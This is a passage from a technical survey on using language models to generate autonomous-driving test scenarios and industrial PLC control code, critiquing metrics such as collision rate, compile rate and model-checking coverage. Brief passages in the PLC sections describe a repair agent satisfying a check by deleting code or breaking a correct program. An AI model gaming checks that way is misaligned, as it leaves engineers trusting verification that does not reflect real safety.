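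The restricted description also limits which crashes the system can represent. Its grammar allows only two types of road user, cars and trucks, so a report about a cyclist doesn't fit. The prompt lets the model create a new entry when none of the listed ones matches, but the templates may have no code for it. The model also checks its own work, so it may repeat its misreading of a sketch.

### Which errors each design prevents

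The figures for how many generated programs run aren't directly comparable. Bauerfeind and colleagues count programs that compile, Gao and colleagues count programs that run in the simulator, and the PlannerForge figure of 193 requires a motion planner to complete a drive, even if the drive ends in a collision. The tests also differ in difficulty. The designs are easier to compare.

| What the language model produces | Errors the design prevents | Errors that remain |
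|---|---|---|
| A whole Scenic program | None in advance, though the compiler rejects bad syntax | Invented functions, missing vehicles, impossible positions |
| A description, matched to tested code | Invented functions | Code that doesn't fit the description, situations missing from the library |
| A program written in parts | None with certainty, though the parts clash less often | Faulty code in any part, wrong movements |
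| A form, completed by map data and a traffic simulator | Lanes that don't exist, impossible movements | Misread requests, situations the form can't express |
| A form, completed by Scenic templates | Most syntax errors, roads of the wrong shape | Misread reports, unsuitable defaults, crashes the form can't express |

A form combined with a traffic simulator is a good starting point for a developer who needs thousands of ordinary traffic situations on real roads. Someone investigating one unusual manoeuvre probably needs Scenic, and has time to correct a program that doesn't run.

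None of the five designs prevents a scenario that runs but differs from the request. If the request was for the car in front to brake but the program makes the car behind brake, the simulation will still run and the ego vehicle will pass the test. Bauerfeind et al. and Gao et al. both relied on people to compare the simulations with the descriptions, which uses up some of the time the models save.

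## What a generated driving scenario can show

A test engineer runs a generated scenario, and the ego vehicle crashes. The obvious conclusion is that the driving software has a safety fault, but the crash supports it only if four things are true:

- The scenario matches its description.
- It is physically possible.
- It is realistic enough to matter.
- A competent driver in the ego vehicle's place could have avoided the crash.

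Whether a generated scenario matches its description matters mostly for diagnosis. If an engineer requests a lead car that brakes and gets a car that cuts in from the side, the crash may still expose a fault, but the engineer will look for it in the wrong part of the software. It matters more that the scenario is physically possible, because a car that jumps 30 metres between two time steps can hit the ego vehicle however well the ego vehicle drives. PlannerForge prevents such jumps by using a traffic simulator to compute the motion. Realism is harder to establish, and researchers seldom check whether a crash was avoidable.

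### Time to collision

A common measure of how dangerous a scenario is, according to Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing*, is time to collision (TTC). This is the time left before two vehicles touch if both keep their present speed and direction. For one car following another in the same lane:

TTC = gap / closing speed

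Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 10. The closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds. If the car ahead were stationary, the TTC would be 1.3 seconds. If both cars were going 15 metres per second, the TTC would be infinite, even with a gap of only 2 metres. Researchers usually report the lowest TTC during a run, sometimes with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

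A low TTC shows that a collision was close, but it doesn't show whether the ego vehicle could have prevented it. A car travelling at speed v needs a constant deceleration of v²/2d to stop within a distance d. For a stationary obstacle, d equals v × TTC, so:

required deceleration = v / (2 × TTC)

At a time to collision (TTC) of 0.5 seconds, a car travelling at 2 metres per second needs to brake at only 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle, while a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs to brake at 10 metres per second squared.

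### A crash that no planner could prevent

That second car would face this situation if a stationary obstacle appeared 5 metres ahead of it. Ordinary tyres on a dry road can slow a car at about 8 metres per second squared, so the car can't stop in time even if it brakes at once. It can't swerve in time either, because moving 2 metres sideways in half a second would take a sideways acceleration of 16 metres per second squared, about twice what the tyres can provide. Since every planner would crash here, the crash can't show whether the planner under test is good or bad.

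Other data from the same run, such as the impact speed, may still be useful. A car that brakes fully at once hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second, while one that never brakes hits it at 10. If the obstacle was a child stepping out from behind a parked van, a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. To test for that, the scenario has to start early enough for the ego vehicle to slow down before the child appears.

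The collision rate, the share of scenarios that end in a crash, does not reflect these differences. A generator that always drops an obstacle 5 metres ahead of the car would score 100% and reveal no faults. If another generator produced 100 scenarios and 20 ended in avoidable crashes, it would score only 20%, although all 20 crashes would be worth investigating.

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 studies from a literature search in April 2025. Ten of the studies used the collision rate to measure how effective their scenarios were as tests, but only two of those ten also measured whether a plausible driving solution existed. Thirteen studies treated a low collision rate as a sign of realism, because unintended crashes are rare in ordinary traffic. One generator in the survey produced some crashes for which the ego vehicle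 was not at fault.

### Editing the path of the most dangerous vehicle

Researchers can make a dangerous scenario by changing how one vehicle moves in a safe recording. In *From Words to Collisions*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) used language models to do this and to judge how dangerous a scenario is. They first ran a motion planner in 6,000 recorded traffic situations. It reached its goal without a collision in more than 4,700 and crashed in about 1,000.

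The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro written accounts of 100 runs with a crash and 100 without, and asked it to identify the crashes. When the text listed every vehicle's position in map coordinates, the model detected 12% of the crashes. When the text described the other vehicles from the ego vehicle's viewpoint, such as "approaching from the front", the model detected 96% but also reported crashes in 20% of the runs without one. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed crashes and false alarms, rose from 0.21 to 0.87.

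This job doesn't need a language model, because the simulator had already recorded which runs ended in a crash. The model's answers were graded against that record. The model could be more useful for prediction. From one second of traffic history, it correctly identified 84 of 100 situations that were about to become dangerous and 82 of 100 that were not. But it took several seconds per answer, which is too slow for a moving car.

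To generate a new scenario, ordinary code computes the time to collision (TTC) and smallest distance for each nearby vehicle. The language model uses these figures to choose an attacker, then writes several new paths for it. The model scores each path from 5 (very low risk) to 0 (a collision), and the system keeps the path with the lowest score.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated the generator on one scenario, from Antwerp, in which the edited path led to a collision. They didn't check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it, and their scoring gives the best possible score to a path that makes escape impossible. The edited path may also be physically impossible, since most of this tool's edits failed the check for physical possibility in the comparison with PlannerForge.

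### Choosing a dangerous behaviour and refining it

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking to Collide*, have the model choose a behaviour instead of writing coordinates. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the recent motion of the ego vehicle and a nearby vehicle, and selects the nearby vehicle's most dangerous behaviour from a library, such as an aggressive cut-in.
2. Code written by a language model calculates where that behaviour would take the vehicle, and a planner draws a smooth path to that point.
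3. A simulation tests the path. If it isn't dangerous enough, a language model changes the code and the system tries again.
4. The system stores the finished code under the name of the behaviour, so that it can reuse the code when a similar situation comes up.

The last step makes the system fast enough, in principle, to generate scenarios while a test is running. If no stored behaviour fits, the model can add a new one. In one case, it generated a high-speed merge from the side during a double left turn. The first version caused no collision, so the system made the merge more aggressive until the merging vehicle deliberately moved into the ego vehicle's path and hit it.

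The researchers tested the system on 81 recorded situations from Waymo, a robotaxi company. DeepSeek-R1 chose the same behaviour as human annotators in 81.5% of them. Collisions occurred in 75% of the generated scenarios and in none of the original recordings. The average lowest time to collision (TTC) fell from 1.62 seconds in the recordings to 1.08 seconds in the generated scenarios. These two results are hard to reconcile, because TTC should reach zero when vehicles touch. If it reached zero in three-quarters of the generated scenarios, the lowest TTC in the remaining quarter must have averaged more than 4 seconds, well above the average for the original recordings.

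To check realism, Mei and colleagues compared the speeds and accelerations in the generated paths with those in the recordings. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and got 0.141 for speed and 0.138 for acceleration. Sideways acceleration exceeded 4 metres per second squared, the threshold for abnormal, only 0.17% of the time. These results are good evidence that the vehicles moved in physically possible ways, but weaker evidence that real drivers would behave like this, because a driver can deliberately ram another car at an ordinary speed.

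The comparison of motion doesn't show whether the crashes were avoidable. In another of the paper's examples, an oncoming car goes straight instead of turning right and hits the ego vehicle, which is turning left. Left-turning drivers normally have to give way to oncoming traffic, so this crash might reveal a real fault if the ego vehicle could tell in time that the other car wasn't turning. The paper doesn't name any driving software that controlled the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle only repeated its recorded drive, it couldn't react, and the 75% describes only the generator.

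### Whether language models can judge realism

Comparing speed distributions can't detect behaviour that is possible but absurd, so some researchers have language models judge realism instead. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism of Driving Scenarios* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveRLR to measure how consistent these judgements are. The tool takes scenarios from a dataset built under realism constraints, makes small changes to values such as a vehicle's position or speed, and has a model judge every version several times.

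| Model | Judged realistic (%) | Robustness, all scenarios | Lowest and highest robustness by road |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.27 | 10.74 | 7.16 to 16.87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.73 | 12.37 | 11.75 to 13.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.64 | 12.90 | 9.13 to 17.05 |

The robustness score runs from −5 to 20, and a higher score means more consistent and confident judgements. Scores also varied with the weather, with GPT-5 scoring 13.39 on sunny days and 8.66 on rainy nights. A developer who used GPT-5 to filter scenarios might therefore discard more of the good ones on some roads, or in the rain, and end up with too few scenarios to test those conditions.

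Wu and colleagues presume that every version in the test is realistic, so a model that approved everything would score 100%, and GPT-5's low score could mean that it is stricter rather than less accurate. Some of its rejections may be right, because DriveRLR can change a position by multiplying it by 1.01. If positions are measured from the corner of a map, a car 500 metres from that corner moves 5 metres, which could put it in the wrong lane or inside another car.

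One proposal is to use the robustness score to guide scenario generation. That would be risky without first testing whether the models can reject bad scenarios, because the generator would learn to produce whatever the models accept.

### From many passes to a safe car

Passing a generated scenario is informative only if faulty software might have failed it. A developer whose software passes a very large number of scenarios might therefore be wrong to conclude that it is safe, because the scenarios may have been too easy. If an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the car has to brake at only 1 metre per second squared to stop in time, and even badly designed software will probably pass.

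Suppose the scenarios are hard enough and the software passes 300,000 of them without a failure. If each was an independent random draw from the generator, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the software fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 scenarios, given the mix of scenarios this generator produces. Converting that figure into a crash rate on the road would require knowing how often each situation occurs there, and the figure doesn't cover situations the generator never produces.

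A test set's coverage is how much of the range of traffic situations it includes. According to Song and colleagues, SOTIF, a safety standard for road vehicles, sets the goal of testing all relevant scenarios. To work towards this goal, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) used a language model to generate the 300,000 scenarios in *AgentDrive*. The scenarios vary systematically along seven axes: scenario type, driver behaviour, environment, road layout, objective, difficulty and traffic density.

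Seven axes with six options each would give 279,936 combinations, and 300,000 scenarios could include each of them about once. With ten options each, there would be 10 million combinations, and at least 97% would be missing. Even a complete set would test each combination with only one or a few sets of speeds and distances, so it could easily miss a defect that appears only when a car cuts in 18 metres ahead. The axes also limit coverage to the kinds of variation that somebody thought of.

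Language models may help identify more hazardous scenarios. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of automatic emergency braking at the chip company Qualcomm, in which language models helped find 20% more such scenarios than manual methods did. That is useful, though it doesn't show how many hazards both methods missed.

Repetition makes a test set look larger than it is, because one weakness in the software may decide the results of a thousand variations on a braking lead car. Language models add to this problem by favouring common patterns. One study in the survey by Song and colleagues also found that they handle small numerical differences poorly, so its system used random changes instead of the language model when a scenario was already close to causing a failure. The memory in Mei and colleagues' system may also add repetition, since it reuses the same code for every situation that seems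 familiar.

Song and colleagues list 27 limitations of generative models in driving tests, 11 of them about language models. Those 11 include invented details, trouble with complicated requests and different results for requests that mean the same thing. Five of the other 16 describe the same problem in different types of model, which do badly on situations that are missing or rare in their training data. For example, one traffic generator got worse when its scenarios included cyclists. The list covers problems that researchers have met or discussed, but it does not show how common they are. Newer models have probably reduced some of them.

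A generated scenario also can't test what the simulator leaves out. The simulator used for *From Words to Collisions* is two-dimensional and gives the planner each vehicle's position directly, so passing a test there is no evidence that the cameras would detect those vehicles. Song and colleagues mention an accident in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a truck against a bright sky. A planner that received the truck's exact position could pass a simulation of that accident every time. More detailed simulators such as CARLA model cameras, but Wu and colleagues point out that simulators still struggle to reproduce how real vehicles move.

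### Avoidability filters, crash data and human review

Developers can use a simple calculation to filter out many generated scenarios in which a crash is unavoidable. The table shows the results for a car travelling at 10 metres per second when a stationary obstacle appears. The last column includes an assumed delay of 0.3 seconds before the car starts braking, during which it covers 3 metres.

| Obstacle appears at (m) | TTC (s) | Braking needed, no delay (m/s²) | Braking needed, 0.3 s delay (m/s²) |
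|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

With a limit of 8 metres per second squared, the filter rejects the obstacle at 5 metres and keeps those at 10 metres or more. The car can avoid the obstacle at 8 metres only if it reacts almost instantly. Someone has to decide how quickly a good system should react, because a slow reaction may be the fault the test is meant to find.

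Moving traffic and steering make it harder to calculate whether a crash was avoidable. A developer can then run a second planner that knows in advance how every vehicle will move, and discard the scenario if that planner can't find a safe path. This filter may keep scenarios where no driver could have known about the escape. The developer can also change the settings of the software under test, since a crash was avoidable if some reasonable settings prevent it.

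Comparing two versions of the driving software on the same scenarios reduces the need to filter out scenarios where a crash is unavoidable. Both versions crash in those, so any difference in their crash totals comes from the other scenarios. The comparison gives good evidence about which version handles the scenarios better, but it doesn't show that either is safe enough.

Real crash data is the best answer to doubts about realism, because the situation has already happened. In one system Zhao and colleagues describe, a language model compares the simulated crash with dashcam video of the original and revises the scenario until the two are similar. Crash data doesn't establish whether the driver could have avoided the crash. It also reflects the mistakes people make, so it may contain few tests for mistakes they are unlikely to make, such as overlooking a truck because the sky behind it is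 bright.

Human reviewers can check all four conditions, but at one minute per scenario, reviewing 300,000 of them would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Language models aren't yet a proven replacement. When GPT-4V, a 2023 model, judged answers about unusual driving scenes, it agreed with people only about 70% of the time, according to Song and colleagues.

Developers should have people review a random sample of the passes as well as the crashes, especially if they intend to cite the passes as evidence of safety. Reviewing the crashes is a sensible way to find out whether they reveal real faults, but it doesn't detect mistaken passes, such as a test in which the pedestrian has crossed before the car arrives.

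## Generating and verifying code for industrial controllers

Most research on generating code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) uses Structured Text, one of five PLC languages defined by the standard IEC 61131-3. Three of the five are graphical, and Structured Text is the most similar to the programming languages that are most common in models' training data. Models still have difficulty with it because companies rarely publish their control programs, which leaves few examples for training.

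### An interlock for a motor

Suppose two electrically operated switches, called contactors, connect a motor to its supply, one for each direction. If both close at once, they short-circuit the supply. The controller therefore needs an interlock, which is logic that blocks one action while another is under way. This program is a plausible first attempt:

```
FUNCTION_BLOCK MotorControl
VAR_INPUT
    ForwardButton, ReverseButton, StopButton : BOOL;
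END_VAR
VAR_OUTPUT
    Forward, Reverse : BOOL;
END_VAR

IF ForwardButton AND NOT ReverseButton THEN
    Forward := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF ReverseButton AND NOT ForwardButton THEN
    Reverse := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF StopButton THEN
    Forward := FALSE;
    Reverse := FALSE;
END_IF;
END_FUNCTION_BLOCK
```

A BOOL variable is true or false, and ":=" assigns a value. The lines run from top to bottom in each scan, and the two outputs operate the contactors. A function block keeps its values between scans, so the motor continues to run after the operator releases the button.

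The requirement "never both at once" becomes the following property, which must hold at the end of every scan:

G ¬(Forward ∧ Reverse)

The program ignores the direction buttons if someone presses both together, which may look like enough. A model checker would return this counterexample:

| Scan | Button pressed | Forward at end of scan | Reverse at end of scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | off | off |
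| 1 | forward | on | off |
| 2 | reverse | on | on |

In scan 2, the operator has released the forward button, so the second IF statement turns Reverse on. Nothing has turned Forward off. The program compares the buttons when it should compare the outputs, and the repair changes two conditions:

```
IF ForwardButton AND NOT Reverse THEN
    Forward := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF ReverseButton AND NOT Forward THEN
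    Reverse := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

Now the second statement does nothing in scan 2, and the operator has to press stop before reversing the motor. If someone presses both direction buttons while the motor is off, the first statement turns Forward on, and the second does nothing because Forward is already on.

Removing one counterexample doesn't rule out others, so the checker has to run again. The repaired program can reach only three states: off, forward and reverse. The three buttons have eight combinations, which gives 24 cases, and each leads to one of the same three states. The property therefore holds however long the program runs.

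A program that never starts the motor would also satisfy the property. To exclude it, engineers need another property for each direction. The one for forward could be "if the motor is off and the operator presses only the forward button, Forward is on at the end of the scan". Without the matching property for reverse, a language model could remove the counterexample by deleting the code for reverse.

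### What each check establishes

A compiler checks that a program follows the rules of the language and uses each type of value correctly. Both versions of the motor program compile.

Static rules flag suspicious patterns in a program's text without running it. One common rule is that each output should be assigned in only one place. This rule would catch the two conflicting valve commands in the overflowing tank's program. But it can't distinguish the faulty motor program from the repaired one, because both break it by turning each output on in one place and off in another.

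Model checking does separate them. A tool first turns the program into a transition system. Each state is one combination of all the values the program remembers, and each transition is one scan with one combination of inputs. The checker then looks for a path from the starting state to a state that violates the property.

The motor program has so few states that a person could check it by hand. Adding a half-second pause between directions, to let the motor slow down, may multiply the number of states by about 50, because with a 10-millisecond scan the timer counts through about 50 values. A 16-bit whole number has 65,536 possible values, and two such numbers have about 4.3 billion combinations. This growth, called state explosion, can make a complete search impossible.

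Model checkers handle large numbers of states by representing sets of them as formulas instead of listing each one. They can also simplify the program, for example by letting a timer run out in any scan. This covers every real timing but also some impossible ones, so the checker may report a counterexample that could never happen.

Another option is bounded model checking, which examines every possible run up to a fixed number of scans. It needs a bound of at least two scans to find the motor fault. If a fault appears only after a ten-minute timer runs out, the bound has to be 60,000 scans, and passing a check with a bound of 100 doesn't show whether the program has that fault.

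Even when its search is complete, formal verification covers only the specified properties, and only for the kinds of program the tool can model, as *SemaPLC* (2026) notes.

### Feedback from a compiler and a model checker

LLM4PLC, the system that Fakih and colleagues tested on a miniature factory, sends the results of automatic checks back to the language model, and an engineer can add corrections in each round. The model first plans the program as a series of states, then writes the code. The open-source compiler MATIEC checks the code, and the system returns one error at a time to the model because a single missing semicolon can cause several later error messages.

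The warehouse program shows the kind of mistakes this loop corrects. The first draft declared a variable as a tuple, a type that Structured Text doesn't have, and the model replaced it with an array. The draft also had a mistake that wouldn't have stopped the code from compiling. It omitted the plan's condition that the red button should work only if the machine isn't already holding a component.

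Once a program compiles, the system runs the model checker nuXmv. However, nuXmv checks a file that the language model writes from the description of the plant. For the motor, the language model might put the correct interlock in that file and the faulty one in the Structured Text. nuXmv would then report success, and the faulty program would go to the controller.

Fakih and colleagues report that their pipeline raised the share of 40 test files that compiled from 47% to 72%. The best result, 29 of the 40, came from Code Llama 34B, an open model that they had trained further on PLC programs and given an example in its prompt. Compiler feedback helped more than any other addition to the pipeline. The model checker was not used in this test, so the 72% does not indicate how often the programs would meet a safety requirement.

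A panel with PLC experience also rated programs without knowing which model had written them. The average correctness score rose from 2.25 out of 10 for GPT-4 alone to 7.75 for GPT-4 with the pipeline. This is better evidence that the programs did what they should, although the ratings are opinions rather than test results. Members of the research team took 12 hours on average to write the warehouse program by hand, while the pipeline took six minutes, after 32 hours spent preparing the trained model.

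Much of the benefit may have depended on the engineer. In *AutoPLC*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reran the pipeline automatically with GPT-4o on 718 programs from the library that Fakih and colleagues had used. Of the generated programs, 30.7% compiled, compared with 35.5% for GPT-4o without the pipeline. MATIEC sometimes rejected correct code, which misled the model, and GPT-4o had difficulty writing valid files for nuXmv. Yang and colleagues conclude that formal verification still needs a person.

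### Checking the program itself

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Agents4PLC* that LLM4PLC verifies a design rather than the code that will run. Their system uses PLCverif, a conventional tool, to translate the generated Structured Text for a model checker, so a fault in the program also appears in the translation.

The system divides the work between five agents:

1. A retrieval agent searches manuals and example programs for relevant material.
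2. A planning agent writes several plans and ranks them.
3. A coding agent turns the highest-ranked plan into Structured Text.
4. A validation agent compiles the program and checks its properties, using nuXmv for a full search or CBMC for a bounded one.
5. A debugging agent receives any error or violated property, works out which lines could be responsible and proposes a change.

If the program still fails after a fixed number of repairs, the system moves on to the next plan.

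Liu and colleagues tested the system on 16 easy tasks and 7 medium ones, with 101 properties that people had written and checked. Using GPT-4o, the system produced programs that compiled for all 23 tasks. Ten programs passed the final test, eight for easy tasks and two for medium ones. They also ran LLM4PLC with GPT-4o and without an engineer. Of its programs, 18 compiled and two passed.

Liu and colleagues don't make clear what counts as a pass. They define it in one place as compiling and meeting the requirements, and in another as at least 80% of the generated code compiling. The second definition can't be the one they used, because every program compiled and most didn't pass. They also count a task as "verifiable" if the system can produce a checkable model for at least 80% of its properties. LLM4PLC passed two tasks although none of its programs were verifiable, so a pass can't always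 have required a formal check. If a program could pass by meeting only 80% of its properties, a motor program that violated the interlock but satisfied four other properties would still pass.

The experiments give little evidence about which agents matter. The full system passed 10 tasks. It passed 12 without retrieved examples for the coding agent and 10 with simpler instructions for the debugging agent, but differences this small could be chance. ChatDev, a general-purpose team of software agents, passed nine according to the paper's text, but its figures are blank in the results table.

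Repair from counterexamples is the most attractive part of the design, because a counterexample identifies the failed property for the debugging agent. Liu and colleagues report how many attempts each program needed to compile, but they don't report how many violations the debugging agent fixed. Thirteen of the 23 programs failed even with the debugging agent.

### Vendor dialects and vendor compilers

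A program for one company's controllers may not compile for another's. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Extensible Structured Text Generation in PLCs* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the AutoPLC paper, gives the example of END_IF, which needs a semicolon after it in Siemens' version of Structured Text but not in CODESYS, another widely used platform. Vendors also add hundreds of their own functions.

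AutoPLC collects two libraries for each vendor, one of finished programs with their requirements and one of built-in functions. For a new task, a language model first writes a plan in ordinary English rather than pseudocode, because it tends to copy pseudocode syntax into the program. The system finds five similar programs, keeps the three most useful and selects functions that fit the plan. The model then writes the code.

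The vendor's software compiles the generated code and lists the errors. The model repairs faulty declarations first, since one undeclared variable can cause an error on every line that uses it. The model replaces only the faulty pieces, for up to three rounds.

The table gives the share of programs that compiled. AutoPLC used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Test set | Tasks | Claude alone (%) | AutoPLC (%) | Without similar programs (%) | Without repair (%) |
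|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAT library, CODESYS | 718 | 57.7 | 92.9 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| Siemens function library | 151 | 15.2 | 92.7 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Siemens competition | 45 | 26.7 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.4 |

Providing similar programs as examples and repairing the generated code both help most with the Siemens dialect, in which the model is less proficient. However, the examples came from the same collections as the test tasks. Yang and colleagues excluded examples whose names overlapped with the task, but some with similar logic probably remained. They argue that real projects also have such examples, which is likely for routine functions but less likely for an unusual machine.

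Whether a program compiled was a poor guide to whether it worked. Yang and colleagues tested AutoPLC's programs for 71 tasks, and only 35 passed every test. MapCoder, a general code-writing system whose programs compiled far less often, passed on 34 of the same tasks. AutoPLC's advantage was therefore almost entirely in producing code that compiles. More recent benchmarks, including *PLCWorld* (2026) and *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), focus on how generated programs behave when they run.

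Yang and colleagues also used Liu and colleagues' 23 tasks, and report 78.3% for AutoPLC against 60.9% for Agents4PLC. The 60.9% equals 14 of 23, and Liu and colleagues counted 14 tasks as verifiable, but only 10 passed. The two percentages may therefore measure different things, so it's hard to tell how large AutoPLC's lead is.

Five people with PLC experience reviewed a sample of the programs. Those that compiled scored 4.53 out of 5 for safety on average, but the reviewers' comments identified specific faults. One program didn't handle a frequency of zero or below, which could cause a runtime error. Another based its interlock between forward and reverse on the state of a button. The reviewer objected that a relay takes time to act, so the button's state doesn't show whether the relay has switched. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks include little complex control logic such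 as interlocks.

### Diagrams from plant requirements

Engineers often program large plants, such as refineries and power stations, with function block diagrams, a graphical language in which they connect ready-made blocks for sensors, valves and controllers. They work from a control narrative, a prose document of 5 to more than 500 pages that sets out the requirements. One requirement might be that acid may flow into a reactor only while its level is between 20% and 90%.

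Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Spec2Control*, describe a system for this work at the automation company ABB. It has seven steps:

1. Choose how to divide the narrative, usually by section.
2. Extract the text of each part.
3. Use a language model to select the block types and a control strategy, such as keeping two flows in a fixed ratio, and to find any existing logic that the new diagram must connect to.
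4. Have the model create the blocks, connect them, set their values, add interlocks and alarms, and check the result for completeness.
5. Convert the result into a diagram with ordinary code.
6. Open it in a programming tool, where an engineer can test and correct it.
7. Install it on the controller.

The blocks come from a tested library, so the model can't introduce a fault inside a valve controller, but it can still connect the wrong blocks or write a faulty condition between them.

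Customers' narratives are confidential, so Koziolek and colleagues used a language model to write ten realistic ones, which control engineers checked. The narratives cover processes such as fertiliser, steel and paper production, oil refining, seawater desalination and waste water treatment. The researchers built a reference diagram for each of the 65 sections, and experts reviewed the diagrams. GPT-5 chose the right control strategy every time, made 98.6% of the required strategy connections correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly.

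The 98.6% covers only a small part of the work, about three connections per section, while the reference diagrams had up to 68. Koziolek and colleagues left out "glue logic" (the conditions, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks) because engineers can write it correctly in many ways. Interlocks depend heavily on this logic. The researchers report that GPT-5 turned written interlocks into correct conditions, but they give no score for this. They also found that when the block library made a safety feature, such as a permitted range, awkward to build, the model sometimes invented its own logic and sometimes left the feature out.

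They estimate that the system saves engineers 94% to 96% of their time, based on five minutes of corrections compared with 86 to 128 minutes of drawing a diagram by hand. This excludes the time needed to review what the diagram does, which is about 43 minutes either way. Including the review would reduce the saving to 63% to 72%, which is still large. The manual times are estimated rather than measured.

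Koziolek and colleagues included no simulation or formal verification in their evaluation. They rely on the tests that plants already require before installation, so those tests would have to catch any faulty interlock the engineer overlooked. In trials on commercial projects, the system did equally well on self-contained sections with one control strategy, but each block library needed its own prompts.

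### Who writes the properties

Only two of the four systems include a model checker in their normal workflow, and their headline results measure different things.

| System | Who writes the properties | Headline result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | The language model, with an engineer able to correct it | 72% | Test files that compiled |
| Agents4PLC | People for the benchmark; otherwise the user or the language model | 10 of 23 with GPT-4o | Tasks passed, under an unclear definition |
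| AutoPLC | Nobody for its own 914 tasks | Over 90% | Programs that compiled in the vendor's software |
| Spec2Control | Nobody; experts reviewed reference diagrams | 98.6% | Correct connections for the main control strategy |

The properties needed for formal verification take a lot of work to write. Yang and colleagues left formal verification out of their main test because no public specifications existed and writing them for so many tasks would have taken too much effort. In Agents4PLC, a language model can generate properties from the user's request, industry standards and general safety requirements, but it may make translation errors, as it may with household rules.

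A wrong property can also lead a debugging agent to break a correct program. Suppose a model writes the property "whenever the forward button is pressed, Reverse is off". The repaired motor program violates this if someone presses forward while the motor is running in reverse. The agent could satisfy the property by turning Reverse off and Forward on in the same scan. The new program would still pass the original check, because both outputs would never be on together, but it would switch a running motor directly into the opposite direction.

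An engineer who has time to review only one thing should review the properties the code is verified against. The interlock property, for example, takes one line and stays the same however many times the model rewrites the code.

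## Why verified controller code can still fail in the plant

A model checker can prove that the repaired motor program never turns on both outputs together, but the motor's supply can still short-circuit. Suppose the forward contactor has welded shut. When an operator presses stop, the program turns Forward off, but the contactor stays closed. When the operator then presses reverse, the reverse contactor also closes and shorts the supply, even though the program never had both outputs on in the same scan.

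To get from checked code to a safe plant, an engineer needs a longer argument:

1. The program compiles.
2. It satisfies its properties.
3. The properties cover everything the program must and must not do.
4. The program that passed the checks is the one running on the controller.
5. The plant responds to commands, and its sensors report the results, as the properties assume.
6. Therefore, the plant does its job without causing harm.

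The welded contactor causes step 5 to fail. Three studies from 2026 tested how reliably the other steps work when language models write the code, and one also included a simulated plant.

### Comparing outputs after every scan

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* introduces CycleBench, a set of 301 Structured Text programming tasks. Each task has a hidden reference program, which two PLC engineers reviewed along with the written requirements. The evaluator feeds the same inputs to the reference and the generated program, compares every output after every scan, and fails the generated program if any output differs.

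Eight models wrote programs directly and through adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled but only 72.07% behaved correctly. The gap was just as wide for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), a strong model. When it wrote programs directly, 96.68% compiled and 84.39% behaved correctly. Across all eight models, direct generation succeeded 87.17% of the time when the reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 48.61% of the time when it had more than 80.

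One of the failures was a shift register, a row of four bits that move along one place at a time. At each shift, Q0 takes a new value from the input D0, and Q1, Q2 and Q3 each take the previous value of the bit before them. The reference program starts from the far end:

```
Q3 := Q2;
Q2 := Q1;
Q1 := Q0;
Q0 := D0;
```

GPT-4o wrote the assignments in the opposite order:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
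Q3 := Q2;
```

The first line overwrites Q0 before the second line copies its old value, so the new value reaches all four bits in one scan. The table lists the bits in order from Q0 to Q3.

| Scan | Event | Reference | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | set all bits | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | shift, with D0 = 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | reset all bits | 0000 | 0000 |

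Both versions compile and would satisfy a property such as "after a reset, every bit is off". Verification would expose the fault if someone also wrote a property that described the shift itself.

Suppose the four bits record which positions on a conveyor hold a part. After scan 12, the faulty program records the conveyor as empty when three positions are full, so a loading arm that relies on the record could drop one part onto another. After the reset in scan 14, the bits no longer show that an error occurred.

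Checking less often would therefore miss many faults. The researchers examined 157 behavioural failures in programs that five of the models had written directly. Checking only every fifth scan, plus the first and last scans of each test, missed 34 of them (21.66%). The number missed ranged from 19 to 44 depending on which scan the count started from. Checking only the last scan of each test missed 98.

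CycleBench is sometimes stricter than safety requires. One program failed because it turned on a light one scan late, a delay of a few milliseconds that nobody would notice. It had called a timer before giving it the latest motion-sensor reading. The benchmark is lenient in other ways, since the median task has two inputs, two outputs and only 15 scans of testing. The 72.07% is therefore not an estimate of the share of programs that would be safe to install.

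### Choosing among several programs

The same study offers a partial remedy called CycleGen. A language model first writes tests from the requirements, predicting the outputs for each scan. In a separate conversation, without access to the tests, it writes five versions of the program. Each version that doesn't compile gets one attempt at repair. The system then runs the tests on all the versions and keeps the one that does best.

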